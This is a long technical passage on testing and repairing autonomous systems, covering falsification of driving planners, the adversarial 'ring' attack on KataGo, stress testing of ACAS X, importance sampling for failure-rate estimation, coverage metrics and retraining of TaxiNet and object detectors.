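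Most of the numbers are for Frenetix, a planner that generates many candidate paths and picks the one with the best score. It collided in 20.0% of PlannerForge's generated scenarios and in 6.1% of those from an existing rule-based generator. A higher collision rate isn't necessarily better, since a generator could reach 100% by putting an unavoidable wall in front of the car.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of whether the collisions were avoidable. The language model changed the weights in Frenetix's cost function, for instance to keep more distance from obstacles, and the researchers reran the same 400 scenarios. The collision rate fell from 19.0% to 8.4%, so the same planner could have avoided more than half of the original collisions with different settings. The rest may or may not have been avoidable.

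| Test | Planner | Other traffic | Does it react to our car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer | Hand-written rules | One or four cars at a junction | Yes, with occasional disturbances |
| SafePlanner | Rules and optimisers | One vehicle with a preset manoeuvre | No |
| PlannerForge | Picks from generated paths | Recorded or previously simulated vehicles | No |

Simulated traffic that doesn't react can make a planner look worse than it is. If the car under test slows down for a good reason, a recorded car behind may drive into it where a real driver would have braked. Reactive traffic can hide a planner's mistakes, because cooperative simulated drivers brake to make room for them. Gao, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the other vehicles in PlannerForge ignore the car under test, and they leave closed-loop falsification to future work.

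None of the planners that produced these numbers is a neural network. PlannerForge can also run a learned planner, MP-RBFN, but its developers compare it only qualitatively. The most thorough test of a learned decision-maker against an opponent that reacts was done in a board game.

### An opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them and try to control more of the board. KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code is public. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Without search, the 2022 version was about as good as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than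 any human.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against this version. They allowed it grey-box access, so it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights or compute gradients through them. KataGo itself stayed frozen. The training differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

- The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
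- When its tree search reached KataGo's turn, it asked KataGo's network for the move instead of assuming that KataGo would play as it would.
- It started from random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to stronger versions as it began to win, and later faced a KataGo that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the adversary won by luring KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules in use. When Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

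Repeating the training against the protected KataGo produced a second adversary that exploits a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo at ten million visits, a setting at which one move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

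The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. These amateurs serve as reference players, and their wins show that the failure is avoidable. The adversary also did nothing unrealistic, since it could only place stones or pass, like any player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

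### Why strong play was not enough

Self-play can leave such weaknesses in place, even though each version of the program trains against an opponent trying to beat it. Idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play covers only the positions that two similar players reach. If both copies misjudge ring-shaped groups in the same way, neither has a reason to aim for one or learns to punish it. KataGo's strength is an average over games like these, while the adversary chooses the positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ruled out one alternative cause and consider self-play the likely remaining one, but they have not proved it.

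More search lowered the adversary's win rate but did not fully solve the problem, because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. The weakness isn't unique to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that beat top humans, even though a player this weak should have lost every game.

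### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring trick under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After another 1,155 processor-days of training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again using the ring trick.

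Tseng and colleagues continued this contest and tried two further defences. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. The other changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why the program misjudges large rings. They therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

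| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate, with the program's visits per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97.3% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo May 2024, more again | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% at 65,536 |
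| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR.AI. Every version often lost to a newly trained adversary, but the rows can't be used to rank the defences because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The transformer lost often too, so the convolutional network can't be the sole cause of the weakness.

Most of the successful attacks were new variants of the ring, with a different size or a different shape of stones inside it. A person who understands one variant can defend against the others about equally well, but KataGo seems to have learned the particular examples without the general idea. One attack of a new kind got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

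Retraining did increase the computation needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had never faced the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the defended program's training computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, which suggests that training on enough different attacks might work. Finding them was the bottleneck, since the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side during the nine rounds. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), avoids the computation of training an opponent by searching directly for varied situations in which an agent plays badly, which is closer to classical falsification.

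### Do planners fit the control-system model better?

Learned planners suit falsification better than perception models do in some ways. SafePlanner describes the other vehicle by one of eight positions, one of nine basic manoeuvres, a speed and a distance. These are about as many numbers as the throttle signal of the automatic transmission needs, and an engineer can interpret each one. The simulator can check for a collision or a stuck car without a definition of a pedestrian, and a bad decision is usually more directly linked to a crash than a wrong image label is. These advantages are smaller for end-to-end planners, which reintroduce the problems of testing perception.

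The analogy is weaker for choosing the permitted disturbances. A throttle has a physical range, and a specification can require the car to cope with all of it, but no planner could survive everything that people might do. The tester has to decide which behaviour is reasonable and which crashes count, and small changes in those decisions can turn a failure into an excused crash. The sixth premise holds only after the tester has made these decisions.

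Go also shows that a planner's failures can be hard to find and remove even when the specification is clear. The rules define exactly what the opponent may do and who wins. Yet people had used KataGo for about three years before anyone published the ring attack, and more than a year of retraining did not eliminate the weakness. A road planner faces the same problem with a less clear specification, although most other drivers are not trying to make it fail.

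## From found failures to failure rates

As described in the last section, Apollo's planner failed in 2.5% of SafePlanner's runs, and the 2022 version of KataGo lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. Neither percentage is a failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose the inputs to cause failures.

A counterexample shows that a system can fail, but not how it is most likely to fail or how often. Both depend on p(x), the density of conditions in actual use. The seventh premise, that search results show how often the system will fail, can hold only if testers know this density and correct for how the search selected its runs.

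### Rewarding likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train an adversary by reinforcement learning with three kinds of reward:

- at each step, ln p(x | s), the logarithm of the density of the disturbance x that it chose in state s;
- at the end of a run without a failure, −d, where d is the miss distance;
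- at the end of a run with a failure, a constant that is zero or more.

Probabilities multiply along a run, so their logarithms add. If the gap between the second and third rewards is large enough, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then learns to cause likelier ones. Suppose a collision requires either one manoeuvre that drivers make once in 1,000 opportunities or three manoeuvres that each occur once in 50. The penalty is 6.9 for the single manoeuvre and 11.7 for the three together, so the adversary learns to choose the single manoeuvre.

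The most probable failing run may not belong to the most common kind of failure. If one kind of failure consists of a single run with a probability of 3 in a million, and another has a thousand variants, each with a probability of 1 in a million, an ideal search for the most probable failing run returns the first, even though the second kind is over 300 times as common.

Many simulators don't give access to their internal state, which makes a step-by-step search difficult. Lee and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so a tree search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the run from the start.

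### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace TCAS. The prototypes were compiled programs with hidden memory, so the adversary had to act by choosing seeds.

In the simulation, two aircraft equipped with ACAS X approached each other for up to 50 seconds. A statistical model based on radar data from US airspace supplied their starting positions and the manoeuvres the pilots intended to make. The pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, as defined by the 500 ft and 100 ft limits given earlier.

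Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions from 18 of them. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Other near-collisions required a very fast turn or descent, or a pilot who at first flew against the advisory. Some required an aircraft to swerve vertically just as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider these even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive.

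Tests with three aircraft produced near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. Some of these revealed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

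The 18% is the share of starting positions from which a guided search reached at least one near-collision, not the risk of a collision. Lee and colleagues also quote near-collision rates of about 0.017% for a later prototype and 0.022% for TCAS, measured in direct simulations of almost six million encounters. The guided search produced examples that engineers could study, whereas direct simulation found no near-collisions when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time on a laptop.

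They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary for making only one of them fail. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. The difference agrees with the direct simulations, but 39 to 28 is not the ratio of the two risks, because the researchers kept the ten best runs from each starting position and several may be variants of the same near-collision. The 28 runs came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22.

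### A commercial truck planner

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a planner from the trucking company Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds noise to the truck's perception of the car's position. In 2,000 runs with random noise, the truck never hit the car, while a simple, widely used driver model crashed in 40.1% of such runs.

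The researchers then tried two guided searches, each trained on 1,000 runs and evaluated on 300. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of its 300 runs, but nearly all the collisions followed a similar pattern. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative network on noise patterns, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together and retrains on those. It caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied and the noise that caused them was much more probable. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it could to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues classify the other five as planner failures.

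None of these percentages applies to real roads, since the researchers did not measure the noise of a real sensor. They chose a noise distribution meant as an upper limit on what the truck's safety requirements allow, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a sensor meeting these requirements should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The model scores the noise at each time step separately, whereas a real sensor might place a car a metre too far ahead for several seconds. At 50 m, an error of one metre is half a standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the probability that the sensor places the car at least a metre too far ahead in 50 successive steps is about 3 in 10^26, but a sensor with a lasting bias could do this routinely.

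### Sampling where the failures are

Importance sampling turns runs from a guided search into an estimate of the failure rate. The tester draws disturbances from a density q that makes failures common, then gives each run a weight that corrects for this. Let F(x) be 1 if the disturbance x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P_fail = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The second step only multiplies and divides by q. The last integral is the average of F(x) p(x)/q(x) over draws from q, so after n runs the estimate is

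(1/n) × the sum of F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

If the sampling distribution q makes a failing run a thousand times as likely as it is in actual use, that run counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose x is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when x is above 4. This happens about 3.2 times in 100,000. With direct sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nP_fail), so an error of 10% requires about 3.2 million runs.

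The tester can instead draw x from a normal distribution centred on 4, with the same standard deviation of 1. The weight is then e^(8−4x), and about half of the runs fail. Six draws might be 2.9, 3.4, 3.8, 4.2, 4.6 and 5.1. The first three cause no failure and count as zero. The others have weights of 0.000151, 0.000030 and 0.000004. Dividing their sum by six gives an estimate of about 3.1 in 100,000, which is close to the true value by luck. For a single draw, the variance of the weighted result is about 4.5 times the square of P_fail. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 4.5/0.1², or about 450 runs.

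This 10% is only the sampling error. If the real disturbances have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the system fails about 14 times in 100,000, more than four times as often as the tester calculated. More runs would not reduce the error caused by assuming the wrong standard deviation.

### A sampler in the wrong place

Suppose the system also fails when x is below −3.5, which happens about 23 times in 100,000. The true failure rate is then about 26 in 100,000, but a tester who samples around 4 will still estimate 3.2 in 100,000, because the sampler draws a value below −3.5 only about once in 30 trillion runs. The estimate is also stable across repetitions, so nothing in the results would alert the tester to the second failure region.

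In theory this estimate is unbiased as long as q is above zero wherever a failure can occur (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). A normal distribution meets this condition. The one run in 30 trillion would have a weight of several billion and restore the average, but no tester will see it. Drawing some runs from p, or from a wider distribution, makes such a mistake less likely.

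The best choice of q is p restricted to the failures. Every run then fails and has the same weight, P_fail, so there is no sampling error. But the tester would have to know P_fail already to construct this distribution. Corso and colleagues approximated it in the left-turn study described earlier by working backwards from collisions to estimate the probability of failure in every traffic situation.

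Suppose another driver speeds up with a probability of 1%, and the probability of a crash is 5% if the driver speeds up and 0.05% otherwise. The overall probability of a crash is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005, or about 0.1%, and about half of it comes from cases where the driver speeds up. The sampler should therefore make the driver speed up in about half of the runs instead of 1%. Corso and colleagues could calculate such crash probabilities from a table of situations for two vehicles, but for five they had to combine results for pairs of vehicles.

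Long runs are harder because the weights multiply at each step. If q is off by half a standard deviation at every step, the average squared weight is about 1.3 after one step, 150 after 20 steps and 5 × 10^21 after 200 steps (ten seconds at 20 frames a second). A few runs with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem with a sampler that chooses each disturbance according to the current state. On a simulated pendulum that could fall to either side, the sampler learned to push the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning, and found both kinds of failure. On four simulated systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from direct sampling and other importance sampling methods.

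Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains. In the braking car example with an average delay of 0.1 s, a delay above 0.5 s occurs about once in 150 encounters. The tester first estimates the probability of a delay above 0.25 s, which is about 1 in 12. Starting from those runs, the tester then estimates the fraction that exceed 0.5 s, again about 1 in 12, and multiplies the two probabilities. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this idea with importance sampling for systems with several separate failure regions.

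Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar techniques to test driving systems, but that the large number of scenario parameters limits them.

### Images without probabilities

For a camera network, the hardest part is finding p. A norm bound defines which changes to an image are allowed, but not how often they occur. Under random pixel noise within this bound, the simple obstacle detector in the first section practically never misses the obstacle, but an attacker who aligns equally small changes with the detector's weights hides it every time.

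A threat model describes what an attacker can do, so it doesn't supply the missing probabilities either. How often attacks happen depends on attackers' motives and opportunities, and past frequencies are a poor guide once someone has a working adversarial patch.

Nobody knows the probability distribution of ordinary camera images, so a tester can instead assign probabilities to a few semantic parameters and render images from them. Weather records may show how often an airport has fog, but not how often fog of a particular density, lit from a particular angle, appears in front of a camera. The resulting failure rate therefore applies only to the tester's model of the world and the conditions it includes.

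### A runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimated the failure probability of a neural network that locates the runway during an automatic landing. They varied only two parameters in a flight simulator, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The angle followed a normal distribution with an average of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Distances ranged from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, with shorter ones more probable. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway in it.

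Their method fits a surrogate model that predicts failures, as in Bayesian optimisation, and picks three new tests in each round:

1. A test in a probable region where the surrogate is uncertain.
2. A test on the predicted boundary between success and failure.
3. A test drawn from the predicted failures in proportion to p.

After 333 rounds, the network had failed on 571 of 999 images, but its estimated failure rate was only 0.58%. The figures differ so much because the method picked many of its tests where the surrogate predicted failures, and random draws from p would seldom land there. To calculate the rate, Moss and colleagues applied the surrogate to a grid of 250,000 combinations and added up the probabilities of the predicted failures. The estimate therefore includes any mistakes in the surrogate.

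The method's estimates were off by less than 1% on three artificial problems with known failure rates. Each of the three kinds of test was also tried alone on a problem with two separate failure regions. With only boundary tests, the estimate was off by 94%, evidently because the search kept refining one region and neglected the other. With all three kinds, it was off by 3.6%.

At a failure rate of 0.58%, direct sampling can still give a rough estimate. Moss and colleagues would have expected about six failures among 999 random images. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 17,000 images. Guided sampling saves far more images when failures are as rare as one in a million.

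Moss and colleagues stress that their result depends largely on the assumed distributions, and recommend learning these from flight data. They also suggest adding the time of day, the weather and other airports. Their work supplements the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, so the choice of distribution matters in practice.

The 0.58% is also a rate of component errors per image, not of failed landings. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) shows how a component's failure rate affects the accident rate of a whole vehicle. In one of its experiments, the driving policy causes an accident in 1 in 1,000 cases after a perception failure and in 1 in a million cases after a correct detection. If perception fails for 1 hazard in 10,000, missed hazards cause about a tenth as many accidents as detected ones, and a perfect detector would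 reduce accidents by only about 9%. If perception fails for 1 hazard in 100, missed hazards cause about ten times as many accidents as detected ones, so the detector is the first thing to improve.

### Agents that seldom fail

A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that a search finds no examples to learn from. Corso and colleagues describe a method by Uesato and colleagues that uses earlier versions of the agent to help find failures in the final one. If an early version fails once in 100 runs and the final one once in 100,000, then 10,000 runs of each will produce about 100 failures from the early version and probably none from the final one. The tester can learn from the early failures which situations are dangerous, test the final agent mostly in those, and reweight the results to correct for this selection.

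This works if both versions have trouble in the same situations. A weakness that appeared late in training would be missing from the early failures, so the sampler might rarely test it, as with the second failure region in the example above.

The Go adversary also trained against weak versions of KataGo before strong ones. But it was trained to win, so its results don't measure how likely an ordinary opponent is to play the same moves.

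### When a search finds nothing

If a system fails with probability r in each independent run, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million runs. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

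The runs must be independent and come from the operational distribution. Two thousand frames from one drive don't count as 2,000 runs. The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance and start again whenever engineers change the software. The 2,000 direct runs of the truck planner put its failure rate below about 0.15%, but only for that cut-in and that noise model. The later collisions are consistent with this limit, because the guided searches looked for rare noise.

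A falsifier's runs give no such limit, because a search that gets stuck may run 1,500 variants of one harmless scene. Someone who saw only Ψ-TaLiRo's results for the levitating magnet with the larger permitted error might have concluded that the magnet was safe, but GLLMPro found a violation in every trial. Failed searches are some evidence of safety if the same tool has found similar faults in similar systems, but this relies on a judgement about the tool that the number of runs alone doesn't support.

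Importance sampling can be even more misleading here. If no run fails, the estimated failure rate is zero, and so is its sampling error under the usual formula. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guaranteed error limits for a finite number of runs. These limits cover only sampling error, so a wrong p would still give a wrong rate.

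A practical solution is to search for bugs with a falsifier first, then draw fresh runs from the operational distribution and calculate the limit from those alone.

### Coverage as a stopping rule

Testers also use coverage to decide when they have searched enough. One measure lays a grid over the parameter space and calculates how far each grid point is from the nearest test. Moss and colleagues define it as

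C = 1 − (average of min(dⱼ, δ))/δ,

where dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test and δ is the spacing of the grid. Take braking delays of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 s as the grid, with tests at 0.1 and 0.5 s. The distances are 0.1, 0.15, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 s, and the last counts as only 0.25. Their average is 0.15, so the coverage is 1 − 0.15/0.25, or 40%.

This measure reveals large untested areas, but a fault that occurs only at delays between 0.01 and 0.02 s can go undetected even at full coverage. The grid also grows quickly, reaching almost ten million points with five values for each of ten parameters.

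High coverage doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the failure rate either. On an artificial problem modelled on the runway detector, Moss and colleagues compared their method with a regular grid of tests, using 999 runs for each. The grid covered 77% of the space by this measure, but its estimate was off by 58%. Their method covered 64% and was off by 0.7%, because it concentrated its tests where failures were probable.

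The number of tests can be misleading too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The rest differed from those four only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving.

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, is less directly related to performance on the road. The simple obstacle detector has one unit, so a single image with an obstacle gives 100% neuron coverage, yet an aligned shift of 0.01 per pixel still makes the detector miss the obstacle. In a larger network, two images may activate the same units to different degrees and lead to different answers.

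A search that tries to raise neuron coverage can also produce invalid images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz, two of the generators in Riccio and Tonella's study, both look for inputs that activate new neurons. Half of DLFuzz's recognisable house-number images no longer matched their original label. A tester who stopped at a target level of neuron coverage might therefore have reached it partly with invalid images.

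FalsifAI's results suggest that network activity can still help a search choose its next input. But network activity has no connection to p, so its value doesn't bound the failure rate.

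## Repairing what a test has found

The eighth premise is that engineers can repair a failure once they have found it. This is often straightforward with hand-written software. Kim and colleagues, for example, traced Apollo's failure to change lanes to a single limit that was slightly too low. An engineer can raise the limit, read the code to see what else depends on it and rerun the failed scenarios.

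Such a repair can still go wrong. In the first section's cruise control, a larger multiplier reduces the speed error but can make the loop unstable. There is only one multiplier, though, so an engineer can calculate in advance how large it can safely be.

Engineers usually repair a network by retraining it, which means changing the training images and letting a program adjust the weights. Because the simple obstacle detector uses the same 10,000 weights for every frame, a change that makes it detect one missed obstacle also changes its score for other frames. In a large network, nobody can tell from the weights which answers will change.

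### An aircraft that steers by camera

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) followed a set of faults from discovery to attempted repair. They tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A hand-written controller uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft.

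Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because many test runs started further away, the researchers relaxed this to "eventually[0,10] always (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5 m)". The aircraft now had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and then had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run.

They varied six semantic parameters:

- the starting position across the runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline
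- the starting position along the runway, up to 2,000 m
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m.
- the type of cloud, out of six
- the amount of rain

A Scenic program chose the values, and the flight simulator X-Plane moved the aircraft and rendered the images. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

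In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Failures were common enough to find without a directed search. These rates apply only to the conditions in the Scenic program, and many of its starting positions are probably more awkward than those in ordinary taxiing.

### Tracing the failures to a shadow

Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value of every run against each parameter. The aircraft consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim, but nearly always passed in the late morning. It also veered off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, which interrupted the centreline and the edge markings.

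The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m. the system did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. Bright light alone couldn't explain the afternoon result, because the system worked very well at noon. Comparing the images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appeared in them shortly after noon and moved across them during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

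To test this explanation, they kept the sky clear and the starting position fixed, varied only the time of day, and ran the simulation with and without shadows. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon when shadows were present, and the fluctuations disappeared when they were removed. This is better evidence than the plots alone, because both sets of runs used the same sun positions.

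They then replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading and reran the counterexamples. The system passed every time, so the failures came from wrong estimates. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, give the controller they used for the same taxiing task as

steering = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ),

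where p is the estimated distance from the centreline and θ the estimated heading error. If the estimate of p is always 2 m too high, the controller steers until the estimate reads zero and holds the aircraft 2 m off the centreline. Adjusting 0.74 or 0.44 would not remove that error.

### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues first trained a new network on as many images as the original, drawn at random from their Scenic program. For a second network, they used a sampler that spreads its choices more evenly. For a third, they took half of the images, instead of a fifth, from the stretch around the intersection, and also included more from the start of the runway.

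In a separate experiment, they enlarged the first new network's image set by 20%, using three kinds of extra image, and then continued training the network.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random set | 82% | 3.9% |
| New evenly spread set | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set with more of the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |
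| Random set plus more random images | 85% | – |
| Random set plus images from conditions likely to cause failure | 82% | – |
| Random set plus images of the intersection | 73% | – |

Replacing the original images with a varied random set produced 27 of the 31 percentage points of improvement. The evenly spread set also eliminated the dependence on the time of day and the clouds. But even the third network still typically strayed several metres from the centreline at the intersection, and it did worse than the first two on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues judged a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment.

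The last three rows suggest that simply adding pictures of a known fault can make a network worse. Extra images of the intersection lowered the pass rate from 82% to 73%, while the same number of ordinary images raised it to 85%. Training the same network twice can give slightly different results, so differences of one or two points may be chance, but a drop of nine points is less likely to be.

### Retraining on counterexamples

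In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) had more success with a car detector called squeezeDet. Their program placed one to three cars in pictures of roads and varied the cars' positions and the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. On ordinary test images, 98% of the cars the detector reported were real (its precision), and it reported 98% of the real cars (its recall). An image counted as a counterexample if the detector's precision or recall on it fell below 75%.

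One study added half of the counterexamples to the training set and kept the other half for testing. This raised precision on the test counterexamples by 14 to 16 percentage points, depending on the search method. Cropping, flipping and blurring the old training images raised it by only 5 points. However, the counterexamples gave the retrained detectors 750 new pictures, and the study did not test what 750 ordinary new pictures would have achieved. In the TaxiNet study, adding ordinary pictures worked better than adding counterexamples.

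Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the cycle. The first round of retraining raised precision on the held-back counterexamples from 70% to 82%, but a new search found a set on which the retrained detector reached only 59%. The second round raised precision on that set to 82%, but another search found a set on which precision was 53%. Each search kept only images on which the current detector failed, so the decline from 70% to 59% to 53% doesn't mean the detector was getting worse.

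The search time is more informative. The first search took 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. The researchers stopped a fourth after more than 50 hours. If each search collected the same number of images at the same speed, the share of random images that the detector got wrong fell by more than three quarters over the first two rounds. Some of the earlier repairs weakened slightly, though. The best detector from the third round scored 84% on the first set of counterexamples, compared with 86% for its predecessor.

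These tests covered only the detector. In their work on the simulated car that brakes for cows, Dreossi and colleagues also put a retrained network back into the vehicle. The network classified about 92% of validation images correctly, but the car still hit the obstacle in the positions that had caused problems before, though at a lower speed because the network detected the obstacle earlier. A count of passes and failures would show no improvement, although a slower collision does less damage.

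### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the search for counterexamples into training. In a simple version that Dreossi and colleagues describe, each training step reduces

ℓ(w, x, y) + λ ℓ(w, x + δ, y),

where w stands for the weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer is, and λ sets how much the altered image counts. The program computes the change δ with one gradient step, as in the attacks described earlier. It does this again at each training step, so the network always trains against an attack on its current weights.

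A variant called virtual adversarial training replaces the second term with the difference between the network's outputs for x and x + δ. That term needs no label, so training can include unlabelled images, but like metamorphic testing it misses errors that the network makes identically on both images.

The simple obstacle detector, with its weights of +0.02 or −0.02 and its score of 1.5, shows how this protection can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose 1,000 pixels on the obstacle's outline contribute 0.6 of this score and the other 9,000 contribute 0.9. An attacker who can shift each pixel by 0.01 can lower the outline pixels' contribution by 0.2 and that of the other pixels by 1.8, which is more than the 0.9 they contribute. A detector trained against this attack would do best to ignore those 9,000 pixels. Its score without an attack would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, but the worst attack would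 lower it only to 0.4.

But in fog, the outline pixels might contribute −0.1 and the others 0.5. The original detector would score 0.4 and find the obstacle, while the retrained one would miss it. Retraining against small changes across the whole image could also make the detector easier to fool with a sticker. A sticker that changes 50 outline pixels from black to white, or the reverse, can lower the score by 1. The original detector's score would fall to 0.5, but the retrained detector's would fall to −0.4, and it would miss the obstacle.

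In real networks, the size of these effects depends on the network and the attack. In a related experiment on the cow detector, Dreossi and colleagues changed the loss to penalise mainly confident errors. As they increased the tolerance for less confident errors, accuracy on counterexamples rose from 11% to as much as 89%, but accuracy on the original test set fell from 69% to 50%. They call the result very preliminary. The network had only two labels, and its log-loss was always close to 0.69, the value for a network that gives both labels equal probability, so it may have been doing little more than guessing.

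In a more recent example, the Go program KataGo learned to resist one version of the ring attack but still lost to newly trained adversaries whose attacks were not part of its training.

### Correcting the network's output

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add a check or a correction around it. The cruise control correction by Miao and colleagues takes this approach, and how well it works depends on the controller. They tried three controllers, all of which were safe in every scenario when they received true positions. With corrected readings in bad weather, one was safe in all 15 scenarios and another in only 6.

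The remaining failures therefore probably depended on the controller as well as on gaps in what the correction had learned, because some controllers evidently cope with such gaps better than others. The controller may also have contributed to TaxiNet's failures. It worked when true positions replaced the network's estimates, but another controller might have tolerated more of the network's mistakes.

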